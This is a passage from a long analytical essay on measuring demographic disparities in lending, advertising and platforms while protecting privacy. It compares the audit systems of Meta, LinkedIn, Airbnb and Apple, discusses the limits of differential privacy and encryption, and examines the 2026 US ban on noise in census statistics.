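In the first case, the auditor could scale the weighted gap up from 2 points to 5, much as one corrects randomised labels. In the second, the same correction would turn an accurate gap of 3.1 points into 8. The auditor can't tell from BISG which case applies, and more applicants of the same kind wouldn't help.

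Imana, Korolova and Heidemann show in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* that auditors who ignore errors in estimated race can miss bias in who sees an advertisement. They also cite a study of Uber users in which estimated race made disparities look too large or too small, but could still help find their direction.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory advertising and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements. The resulting Variance Reduction System (VRS) is meant to make the audience that sees an advertisement resemble the audience that was eligible to see it. Meta later voluntarily extended VRS to advertisements for jobs and credit.

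"Variance" here measures how far each group's share of an advertisement's impressions (the times it appears to someone) is from that group's share of all the advertising impressions that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, not the statistical variance. If men received 40% of an advertisement's impressions and women received 60%, and each group's expected share based on those 30 days was 50%, the variance is 10%.

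Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, piece together how the system works from public documents:

1. After every k impressions, VRS counts the advertisement's impressions by gender and estimated race, and adds noise to the counts. Gender comes from users' own profiles and race from BISG, with a 50% probability threshold.
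2. VRS calculates the variance from the noisy counts.
3. A machine-learning module uses the result to raise or lower the advertiser's bid for the next viewer. The module receives a numerical summary of that viewer, but not the viewer's gender or race.
4. Every four months, Meta reports impressions by group to an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, for each housing advertisement with at least 300 impressions. Meta adds noise to these figures as well.

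Under the settlement, the variance by gender must be below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, and the variance by estimated race must be below 10% for 81% of them.

Meta has disclosed neither ε nor k, even to Guidehouse, and the value of ε could greatly affect the measurements. For example, an advertisement with 300 impressions, each to a different person, has a true variance of zero if men and women each receive half, as expected. If each count has Laplace noise of scale 2/ε, the measured variance would almost never exceed 5% at ε = 1, but would do so about 40% of the time at ε = 0.1. Noise can therefore make balanced delivery look unbalanced, and no one outside Meta can tell how often this happens.

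Guidehouse recalculates the variance from the counts Meta supplies and checks it against Meta's figures and the targets. It has no access to Meta's internal data and doesn't run test advertisements. Imana and colleagues point out that even if it did, Meta could attribute any discrepancy to privacy noise. They recommend that future settlements require certification that a company has applied differential privacy correctly.

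They also question the need for the noise, because anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can calculate the BISG estimate. The criticism is fair if Meta only wants to hide estimated race. But Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe the noise as also hiding who saw an advertisement, which a surname and postcode don't reveal. Meta could settle the question by specifying what it is trying to protect.

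### Testing Meta's system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by buying advertisements, so their results don't depend on Meta's noisy counts. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. They used six advertisements for products and services other than housing, such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They measured race and gender separately, with three audiences for each, which gave 36 pairs of runs.

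The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. Meta reports viewers' region but not their race, so the team selected Black voters from some regions and White voters from others. This let them measure the results without BISG's errors.

Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was usually below 5% even without VRS.

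The baseline for these figures is somewhat circular, because the team estimated the expected shares by averaging the results of the VRS advertisements themselves. However, the team also estimated from audience sizes that 43% of the people Meta had matched to accounts were Black, which supports the baseline because it is close to the 42% average under VRS.

With VRS on, however, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. For the hair product, which would otherwise have gone disproportionately to Black women, both groups being compared lost viewers in four of six tests. The team also split the same $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. This usually reached more people in every group than VRS did, so the loss of viewers wasn't inevitable.

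The voluntary extension of VRS to job and credit advertisements changed the audience much less than its use for housing. The audience for the hair advertisement was 60–65% Black without VRS, 43–44% Black when the advertisement was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as employment or credit. This part of the test used only one advertisement, with three audiences for each label.

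Compliance with the settlement can also overstate the benefit to users. An advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have equal impressions by gender, but only one woman would have seen it. The targets also weight all advertisements equally, regardless of size. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements that the team used as a stand-in, exempting the largest 19% would have excluded 79% of the impressions.

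### LinkedIn's encrypted calculation

LinkedIn's system, Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE), divides the work between two internal teams. The responsible AI team has the race data, and a product team has the results of the ranking system under test. Osoba and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The responsible AI team randomises the answers of the roughly 6% of US members who have reported their race. With six categories and ε = 4.5, about 5% of these answers change.
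2. It combines them with BISG estimates. Where someone's probability for one category is above 0.825, it subtracts a small random amount, so that near-certain values don't reveal which members answered the survey.
3. It encrypts the member IDs and race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
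4. The product team encrypts its own member IDs and test results and sends them over. The responsible AI team encrypts these IDs a second time.
5. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so the same member now has the same scrambled ID in both tables. The responsible AI team matches the rows and deletes the IDs.
6. The team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have names or IDs attached. It uses them to weight the test results, which stay encrypted, and adds up the weighted results for each group.
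7. The product team decrypts only the totals and calculates each group's average.

The sixth step relies on additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. It doesn't allow division, so the responsible AI team calculates the numerator and denominator of each fraction separately, then multiplies both by the same random number to hide the totals. If the totals for the lender's group B were 900 and 2,000 and the random number were 37, the product team would see 33,300 and 74,000. It could work out the 45% acceptance rate but not the original totals.

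Differential privacy covers only the survey answers. LinkedIn adds no further noise to the final averages, so someone could compare two nearly identical tests to learn about people who appear in only one. LinkedIn tries to prevent this by requiring approval for each measurement and a minimum number of people. An ε of 4.5 is also fairly weak protection by itself, since it could let someone's confidence in a guess about a respondent's race rise from 20% to 96%. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this ε is high and rely on encryption, deletion and access rules for most of the protection.

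### What LinkedIn's results establish

To check the encrypted calculation, LinkedIn generated rankings for 40,000 artificial searches with known differences in relevance between neighbouring results. The system recovered each difference to within 0.0003, which shows that the encryption and arithmetic worked. But because the race probabilities were unrelated to the outcomes, any set of race weights would have given nearly the same answers. The test therefore couldn't have detected errors in the weights, such as swapped labels for two groups.

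LinkedIn has reported results for two ranking systems. For the first, which ranks members, it looked at pairs of people ranked next to each other, where one was from a historically marginalised group (Black, Hispanic or Native American) and the other was not. If the lower-ranked person in these pairs was regularly more relevant, the system might be favouring the higher-ranked person's group. LinkedIn found no statistically significant sign of this in the top six ranks.

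The second system recommends items to members. LinkedIn compared the quality of its recommendations across six racial groups, using a standard score for how close a ranking comes to the ideal order. The groups' 96% confidence intervals overlapped, which LinkedIn classes as low bias. But every group scored below 80% of the average for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is most likely because the measurement left out members outside the US and in some US states. If so, the results may not apply to those members.

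Neither result rules out a real disparity. The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in BISG, which can make gaps look smaller than they are when names and addresses are poor predictors of race and ethnicity. Osoba and colleagues don't report the smallest disparity either test could have detected.

A sample measurement shows why LinkedIn didn't rely on the survey alone. PPRE estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles, compared with 34.6% and 33.4% among survey respondents. The gap between the groups was similar, but respondents were much more likely to be senior.

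### Why LinkedIn doesn't store randomised labels

LinkedIn considered, but rejected, something close to the reusable list of randomised labels described earlier. It would have randomised the survey answers, stored them in encrypted form, and decrypted them for each measurement under strict access controls. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection. Staff would have run calculations on readable data about identifiable members, and the company would have kept a permanent table with deliberately false information about some of them.

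The second reason is an objection to this kind of sketch that better security wouldn't resolve. At ε = 1, 27% of the lender's labels are false. The auditor knows this, but someone who later finds the table might mistake it for an accurate list of people's races. Clearly marking the table as noisy would reduce that risk, though an applicant might still object to a company keeping a false race beside their name. A noisy count table avoids the problem because it has no row for each person.

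Not storing the labels also weakens the privacy guarantee. LinkedIn creates the race data afresh for each measurement, apparently with new random changes to the survey answers. Under basic composition, ten measurements would then bring a respondent's total privacy loss to ε = 45, whereas reusing one stored answer would keep it at 4.5. To exploit this, someone would have to link the same person's records across measurements, which the encryption and deletion are meant to prevent.

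Osoba and colleagues also found that testing and debugging the two-team calculation took at least ten times as much effort as for a comparable system run by one team.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb has used Project Lighthouse since 2020 to measure how booking success rates differ by guests' perceived race. Perceived race suits this purpose because hosts who discriminate react to what they think a guest's race is. An outside partner supplies the race data.

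Project Lighthouse uses k-anonymity instead of differential privacy. Each person in the released table must have the same values as at least k − 1 others in every column that could help identify them. Bloomston, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse*, give a small example with k = 2:

| Guest | Original record | Released record |
|---|---|---|
| Guest 1 | 1 acceptance, 1 rejection | 1 acceptance, 1.5 rejections |
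| Guest 2 | 1 acceptance, 2 rejections | 1 acceptance, 1.5 rejections |
| Guests 3 and 4 | 2 acceptances and 1 rejection each | Unchanged |
| Guest 5 | 11 acceptances, 1 rejection | Removed |

Guests 1 and 2 become identical because the procedure averages their rejections. Guest 5 has no close match, so the procedure removes that row. This lowers the overall acceptance rate from 74% (17 of 23) to 55% (6 of 11). The error would normally be much smaller in a large dataset, but it still wouldn't be random, because the procedure removes unusual people. If one racial group has more of them, the measured gap will be wrong.

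A second rule, p-sensitivity, requires each set of identical records to contain at least p different values of the protected attribute. Without it, a set containing only one race would reveal the race of everyone in it. But even with p = 2, a set could have 99 people of one race and one of another. Anyone who knew that a guest was in the set could guess that guest's race with 99% confidence. The two Lighthouse rules don't limit how much a release can change such a guess or account for the privacy loss that accumulates over several releases, as differential privacy does.

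Airbnb checks how much anonymisation has damaged the data before using it. It runs this check on a version without perceived race, because it keeps that information apart from users' identities. One measure is the correlation between the original and released values, which is 1.00 for acceptances in the example and 0.58 for rejections. A weakness of this measure is that it leaves out the removed guest, so the score for acceptances is perfect even though that guest had 11 of the 17 acceptances. Airbnb also uses a measure for the whole dataset alongside its column-by-column measures.

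Airbnb found in earlier simulations that it could still detect differences in booking success after anonymisation. In *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) thank outside experts who commented on the method before publication, including reviewers from Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn.

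### Apple's identity cards

Apple has documented one fairness measurement that uses differential privacy. Its IDs in Wallet feature, launched in 2022, lets people in some US states store a driving licence or state identity card on their phone. The state approves or rejects each request, and Apple wants to know whether approval rates differ between groups.

Users can choose to share demographic details to help measure disparities. Apple lists age range, sex and apparent skin tone, and states that differential privacy protects the information before it leaves the phone. It collects the information for 90 days, and users can opt out during that time. Apple's *IDs in Wallet & Privacy*, a notice from December 2025, adds race or ethnicity where available. According to the notice, these details come from the ID card, so Apple doesn't have to guess race from a name. But as with LinkedIn's survey,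 the people who agree to share may not resemble those who don't.

Neither Apple document gives the value of ε or any results. *Eyes Off My Data*, a white paper by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough from the non-profit Partnership on AI, discusses the approach in detail, drawing on two workshops with 38 experts. It doesn't assess how well the approach worked for Apple. Apple helps fund the Partnership and had an employee on its board when the paper came out.

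The experts approved of the 90-day limit, but the paper warns that short limits can hide disparities affecting small groups. If 20 of 500 users belong to a small religious sect, all 20 might have to share their data in the same period for an analyst to see how the group fares. Villeneuve and colleagues suggest that a larger ε may sometimes be justified for such groups, possibly with the groups' support.

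### Who can check the figures

The four systems differ most in what an outsider can verify:

| | Who holds the attribute | Where noise enters | What the company discloses | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Meta, using BISG for race and users' profiles for gender | Counts of impressions, both for adjusting bids and for the reviewer | The method and the compliance figures, but not ε or k | Guidehouse, using Meta's noisy counts, and anyone who buys test advertisements |
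| LinkedIn | The responsible AI team, temporarily, using BISG and survey answers | Survey answers, before the calculation begins | The procedure, ε = 4.5 and a summary of results for two systems | Internal teams; the published account describes no outside audit |
| Airbnb | An outside partner supplies perceived race | No random noise; the procedure averages some values and removes some records | The method and how it measures data loss | Outside experts reviewed the method |
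| Apple | The user's phone | On the phone, before Apple receives the data | The attributes and the 90-day limit, but not ε or any results in its notices | Apple's notices describe no outside check |

None of the four publishes a sketch that outsiders could use to investigate their own questions. Guidehouse's counts come closest, because they show how many impressions each housing advertisement received from each group. For outsiders to use them, Meta would have to disclose the size of the noise and let researchers outside Guidehouse see the counts.

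## What does the guarantee leave unprotected, and who must be trusted?

Differential privacy limits how much a sketch reveals through any one person's entry. People can still use the sketch to guess the group of someone who was never in the data. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the published figures are true.

### Patterns that apply to everyone

Suppose a sketch shows that 45% of group B rent their homes, compared with 30% of group A. Someone who rents then applies for a loan for the first time. This person's data played no part in the sketch, but anyone who has read it can raise their estimate of the chance that the applicant is in B from 20% to

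(0.20 × 0.45)/(0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 27%

Stronger proxies allow better guesses. If 90% of the applicants from one postcode are in B, a newcomer from that postcode probably is too.

The guarantee limits what a release reveals about any one applicant's entry, but it still lets people learn patterns across applicants. Suppose a snoop knows the groups of 99 of the 100 applicants from one postcode. An exact count of each group would reveal the last applicant's group. If the snoop starts from a 90% guess based on the postcode, a release with ε = 1 can move that guess no lower than 77% and no higher than 96%. The noise protects the applicant's own entry, but the snoop could make the 90% guess without that entry.

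Audits exist to find the patterns behind the first kind of inference, so more noise would be the wrong remedy for it. A lender could still use a list of proxies to infer the attribute it is not allowed to use, and this would harm an applicant who had refused to share any data as much as one who had shared it. Only rules about how people use the patterns can prevent that harm.

A model's predictions can also be a proxy for the protected attribute. In *DIKAIOS*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) use data on people whose groups are known to train an attack model to infer a person's group from the target model's prediction. The attack can work even if the target model never used the protected attribute. A 50% cut-off does badly when one group is small, so they tune the cut-off to the data. This improved on earlier attacks by up to 20% on average across five datasets. They note that differential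 privacy doesn't stop attacks of this kind, because they rely on patterns in the population.

The lender's yes-or-no decisions reveal very little about whether an applicant is in B. An accepted applicant has an 18.4% chance of being in B, and a refused one 21.6%. If the demographic parity gap were zero, both figures would be 20% and the decision would reveal nothing about membership, so here narrowing the gap also improves privacy. But when Aalmoes and colleagues tested two training methods designed to narrow gaps, the remaining leakage varied widely with the group's share of the data.

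### Relatives in the same dataset

A person may not be safe even when their record is left out of a dataset, as Bai, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*. If a patient has an infectious disease, deleting the patient's record leaves the records of relatives who caught it, and these are strong clues to the patient's diagnosis. This matters for differential privacy because people often take it to mean that they are about as safe in a dataset as out of it.

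Relatives tend to be the same race, so the same problem arises in an audit. Suppose five applicants are close relatives, all in the same group, and a snoop knows this. Moving all five from A to B changes the count table five times as much as moving one person, so a table with ε = 1 for each person gives the family only the weaker guarantee of ε = 5. The table could then raise the snoop's estimate that they are in B from 20% to as much as 97%. With randomised labels at ε = 1, each relative's label is right 73% of the time, but the majority of the five labels is right 88% of the time.

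Pufferfish privacy deals with this by spelling out what the snoop might know. The holder lists the secrets to protect, such as whether an applicant is in A or B, and a set of plausible probability distributions for the data, which can include the links between relatives. For every distribution θ in the set, the release must satisfy

Pr[output | applicant in A, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output | applicant in B, θ]

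and the same with A and B exchanged. The guarantee then covers what the relatives' records reveal about the applicant, provided that one of the listed distributions is about right.

The weakness of Pufferfish is composition. Bai and colleagues prove that a procedure can leak nothing when the holder runs it once, yet have a good chance of exposing the entire dataset when the holder runs it twice. A toy version shows how. Let θ give everyone an independent 50% chance of being in B, and let the procedure toss a coin:

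- On heads, it publishes which applicants share a group, but not which group is which.
- On tails, it publishes whether the number of members of B among three named applicants is odd or even.

Either answer alone leaves every applicant's chance of being in B at exactly 50%, but with both, the snoop knows everyone's group. The first answer lists who shares a group with whom, which splits the three applicants into two sets. The second gives whether the number of applicants in B is odd or even, which identifies B because one set has an odd number of people and the other an even number. Two runs produce one of each answer half the time. Differential privacy rules out this procedure because switching one person's group would always change the first answer.

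The paper's main result is that Pufferfish privacy losses add up in the ordinary way only if the procedure also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. A holder who wants Pufferfish privacy with losses that add up can therefore take an existing differentially private method and lower its ε to allow for the links between records. For families of up to five, ε = 0.2 per person gives ε = 1 per family. This would raise the noise error in the lender's count table from 0.1 to 0.5 points, still well below the sampling error of 1.25. With randomised labels, the noise error would rise from 3 points to about 16, which is too large to be useful.

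The holder still has to decide which links to protect. A neighbour's group is also a clue to a person's own, and hiding everything that neighbours reveal would hide the residential patterns an auditor may need. Similarly, Bai and colleagues argue that because one contagious person can affect every record, full protection would require the release to look like one from an empty database.

### How a holder can mislead an auditor

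The discussion so far assumes that the holder is honest, but the auditor has no way to be sure of that. Suppose the lender's holder counts 80 accepted members of A as members of B, and 80 refused members of B as members of A. Both groups now appear to have an acceptance rate of 49%. The group sizes and decision totals are still correct, so checking them would not reveal the false counts, even without noise.

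Noise makes smaller lies hard to prove as well. A community group might know of 30 members of B whom one branch refused, while the published count is 25. If the counts were exact, this would prove an error. At ε = 1, noise alone causes a difference of at least five in about one in twelve counts, so the holder can blame the noise.

The holder can also cheat by drawing the noise many times and publishing the result that looks best. At ε = 0.1, the best of 100 draws would typically shrink the lender's measured gap from 5 points to about 2.4, which the usual test wouldn't flag. Redrawing also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the published table depends on 100 releases instead of one.

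The holder can make the gap look smaller without falsifying any figures by choosing which applicants to include. If it leaves out the branch that accepted only 40 of its 200 applicants from B, the gap falls from 5 points to 2.2. An auditor who knows how many people applied would notice that 1,000 applicants were missing. But at ε = 0.1, the noise would easily hide the absence of 50 refused members of B, which lowers the gap to about 3.8 points. The auditor can prevent this by requiring exact totals of acceptances and refusals, which the attribute-only guarantee allows.

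A holder can also weaken the audit without breaking any rule, by choosing a very small ε. At ε = 0.01, the lender's audit would reliably detect only gaps of 29 points or more. It would probably find "no significant disparity" almost regardless of what the lender did, and the holder could say it chose ε to protect applicants' privacy. Nobody can rule this out when a company keeps ε secret, as Meta does. I would expect a sensible regulator to set the smallest gap the audit must detect, and to do so before the holder chooses ε.

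### What encryption fixes

Secure computation is meant to hide each party's data in an audit from the other parties and from the servers they use. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library for this. A company has a model it doesn't want to reveal, and an outside investigator has audit records that include protected attributes. Each splits what it holds into random shares and sends them to three servers.

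Suppose an applicant's entry is 1, meaning group B, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The investigator splits the entry into three shares by picking two random numbers, say 37 and 81, and then choosing 83 so that the total ends in 01. The first server gets 37 and 81, the second gets 81 and 83, and the third gets 83 and 37. No server can work out the entry from its own pair, but the servers can still add and multiply entries by working on the shares. They run the model on every record, count right and wrong decisions in each group, and divide to get the rates. They then send their shares of the rates to the investigator, who combines them.

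The cost depends on how much the parties distrust the servers. These are the times for the library's two test cases, where an "active" attacker may break the agreed steps and a "passive" one only snoops:

| Audit | Three servers, passive | Three servers, active | Two parties, passive | Two parties, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity for a credit model, 200 people | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 4 minutes |
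| Equalised odds for an image model, 56 images | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 1.6 hours | 11.9 hours |

The three-server version is fast because it assumes that at most one server is corrupt. Any two servers hold all three shares between them and could recover everything. In the two-party version, each side has to trust only itself. Running the image model under encryption took nearly all of the 11.9 hours, while computing the fairness figures took under four minutes. An auditor of the lender's past decisions could skip running the model under encryption.

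The investigator receives exact rates. This doesn't harm the people in the records when the investigator supplied those records. But if the lender's developers received exact gaps, they could learn an applicant's group by comparing the gaps for two nearly identical models. Encryption hides the inputs and the intermediate calculations, but not the answer. To prevent this leak, the servers would have to add noise to the answer before revealing it.

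Encryption also doesn't ensure that participants are honest. A server that breaks the agreed steps will fail under the stricter settings, but a company can still submit a fairer model than the one it uses. Pentyala and colleagues suggest combining their library with a method that certifies the model after the audit.

### Other ways to reduce trust

Trusted hardware replaces the servers with a secure enclave, whose operator can't look inside. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program it runs, so the auditor can check that the program adds the agreed noise. An enclave is much faster than secret sharing, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have also broken into enclaves, including in 2018, when the Foreshadow attack extracted secrets from Intel's.

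Having a third party hold people's data removes the conflict of interest, because the audited company no longer produces the counts. But people then have to trust the third party with their data, and the company can still choose which decisions to hand over. In the European Union, the AI Act's ban on sharing special-category data used for bias testing is also an obstacle to this arrangement.

The holder can prove that it computed the noisy table correctly. It first publishes a commitment, which fixes the data without revealing them, and later publishes the table with a cryptographic proof that it follows from the committed data. If the auditor contributes part of the randomness, the holder can't redraw the noise until the result looks good. The proof would still be valid if the committed data contained a column of false labels.

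| Measure | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The answer reveals little about any one entry | The holder can lie |
| Secure computation | Nobody sees anyone else's data | Exact answers leak, and inputs may be false |
| Trusted hardware | The operator can't see the data or quietly change the program | As above, and the chip may have flaws |
| Third-party holder | The audited company doesn't do the counting | One more party to trust, and selective data |
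| Proof of correct computation | The holder can't miscount, redraw the noise or misstate ε | The sealed data may be false or incomplete |

None of these catches the 160 false labels in the example above, unless a third party collected the labels itself. Checking the data against reality would catch them. If the holder has sealed its data, the auditor can pick 200 applicants at random, ask them their group, and have the holder open just those entries. With 160 false labels among 10,000, the auditor has a 96% chance of finding at least one. The 200 applicants give up their privacy towards the auditor, so they have to agree, and the check could miss false labels if the applicants who were mislabeled refuse.

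### Objections that better privacy doesn't answer

The experts Villeneuve and colleagues brought together for the Partnership on AI thought that private data collection alone was not enough to deal with biased algorithms or to make collecting demographic data safe. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics*, a chapter of the same white paper, explains why.

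Some of the harm comes from the categories. If a form offers only "male" and "female", it misdescribes people who are neither, and noise doesn't change that. The chapter recommends asking the affected communities how they define themselves instead of copying a government list. It adds that where gay sex is a crime, for example, people may be more willing to state their sexual orientation if no central database records it. But a longer list of categories means more false labels. With randomised response at ε = 1 and ten categories, only 23% of labels would be true.

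Consent is a second difficulty. The chapter says people should know what a company will do with their data and for how long, and that the company may need to ask for consent again later. Simple opt-outs and short retention periods help, but someone who changes their mind can't be removed from a published sketch that others have already downloaded, even if the company deletes their record.

Correcting for noise doesn't correct for people who don't answer. The chapter cites US census research which found that a question about citizenship made people skip more questions and report fewer Latino household members. Suppose that everyone at the lender states their group except half of the members of B who were refused. The table would show 900 acceptances and 550 refusals for B, an acceptance rate of 62%, and B would appear to be ahead by 12 points. The confidence interval would be narrow even though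 the answer was wrong. The Partnership advises reaching out to communities that are likely to be missing. Better privacy could also persuade more of them to answer, though the chapter has no figures on whether it does.

The last objection is that a company can measure a disparity and then do nothing. The Partnership wants companies to set up processes that require or reward fixing what an audit finds, and to get managers' support beforehand. It also warns companies using the 80% rule not to claim that they are fair to all their users.

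Most of these objections apply to any demographic audit, with or without noise, and going without an audit has drawbacks too. Villeneuve and colleagues acknowledge that some companies avoid collecting the data because knowing about a bias without a plan to fix it could expose them to legal action. They also note that marginalised communities have themselves asked for such data, since nobody can show discrimination without it. I think the communities have the better argument, but it supports measuring disparities and then acting on them, and a private sketch provides only the measurement.

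### The US ban on noise in official statistics

The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June 2026, prohibits "noise infusion" in everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. It defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset. The agencies must instead protect people by coarsening the data, which means rounding figures or merging categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. Confidentiality laws remain in force, so the agencies must provide the same protection with fewer methods.

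The order gives little reasoning beyond calling accurate and objective information a primary objective. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau says the ban also covers synthetic data and swapping, in which an agency exchanges details between records. It concedes that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of published data, especially for small areas and small groups.

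The accuracy complaint has some merit. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines accepts that the 2020 census figures were less accurate than those for 2010. But the 2010 figures contained swapped records, and the Census Bureau later found that swapping didn't stop people from reconstructing individual answers. In Desfontaines's account, the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the figures more useful than the other methods that blocked the attack. The change also made the errors visible and therefore harder to ignore.

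Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leaders in the field co-signed, argues that coarsening can fail at privacy as well as at usefulness. The post imagines two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company, where the agency merges categories so that no figure describes a single business. With some invented numbers:

| Published total | Staff |
|---|---|
| North Bend, brewing and bottling | 15 |
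| South Bend, brewing and bottling | 28 |
| Both breweries | 30 |
| Both bottling companies | 13 |
| The two publicly owned firms (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 18 |

The staff of North Bend's brewery is (30 + 18 − 28) / 2 = 10, and the other three follow by subtraction. The same weakness lets developers recover applicants' groups from exact gaps.

Dwork and the co-signers also call the order political. They say it bypassed legally required procedures, and they quote a complaint from the Center for Renewing America, which the White House budget director founded, that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. The complaint is evidence of what one influential group wanted, but it doesn't prove the department's motive. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*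 (2026) reports that Bureau representatives denied any political objective. Dwork isn't a neutral party, because she helped invent the banned technique, but that doesn't affect the brewery arithmetic.

Accounts differ on how much data will disappear. Talking Points Memo, citing attendees' notes from a conference session on 2 August, reports that officials confirmed the loss of entire datasets. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, writes about the same session that no data products are being discontinued. Both could be right if a product survives with fewer tables.

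The first effect was delay. The Census Project (2026), which speaks for users of census data, blamed the order for holding up the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, the main source of yearly local statistics. The one-year estimates, the survey's first under the new policy, came out on 29 October, according to CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). They cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a shorter supplement (Census Bureau, 2026). On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the five-year estimates, which cover much smaller areas, in January 2027. The Bureau has until 2029 to complete the change in the survey, and it plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

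### What the ban means for audits

The order binds only two agencies, so a lender or a technology company can still publish a private sketch. The order matters most to auditors who estimate race from names and addresses, because they need tables of race for small areas. The tables the Bureau has already published, including those from the 2020 census, stay as they are, but they will get older and their replacements may be coarser.

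Take the applicant whose surname and postcode gave an 86% chance of being in B. If the Bureau merged that postcode with its neighbours into an area that is home to 2% of everyone in B and 1.5% of everyone in A, the estimate would fall to

(0.6 × 0.02)/(0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.015) ≈ 67%

With no table for the area, the estimate would fall to the 60% that the surname gives. Even a perfectly accurate merged table would make the audit worse, because less certain estimates of race tend to hide disparities. Adding noise to the counts would have done less damage, unless the area was very small. An auditor can allow for an error of a few people in a count of 500, but can't recover a count that the Bureau has merged or withheld.

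Auditors also use the American Community Survey to check whether a lender's applicants resemble the people who live nearby, and researchers use its records to test auditing methods. The comparisons for small minorities are most at risk. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) adds that weaker confidentiality could make immigrant families afraid to answer the census. It also describes a proposal to drop the race and ethnicity questions from the census short form, which would remove far more information than any amount of coarsening.
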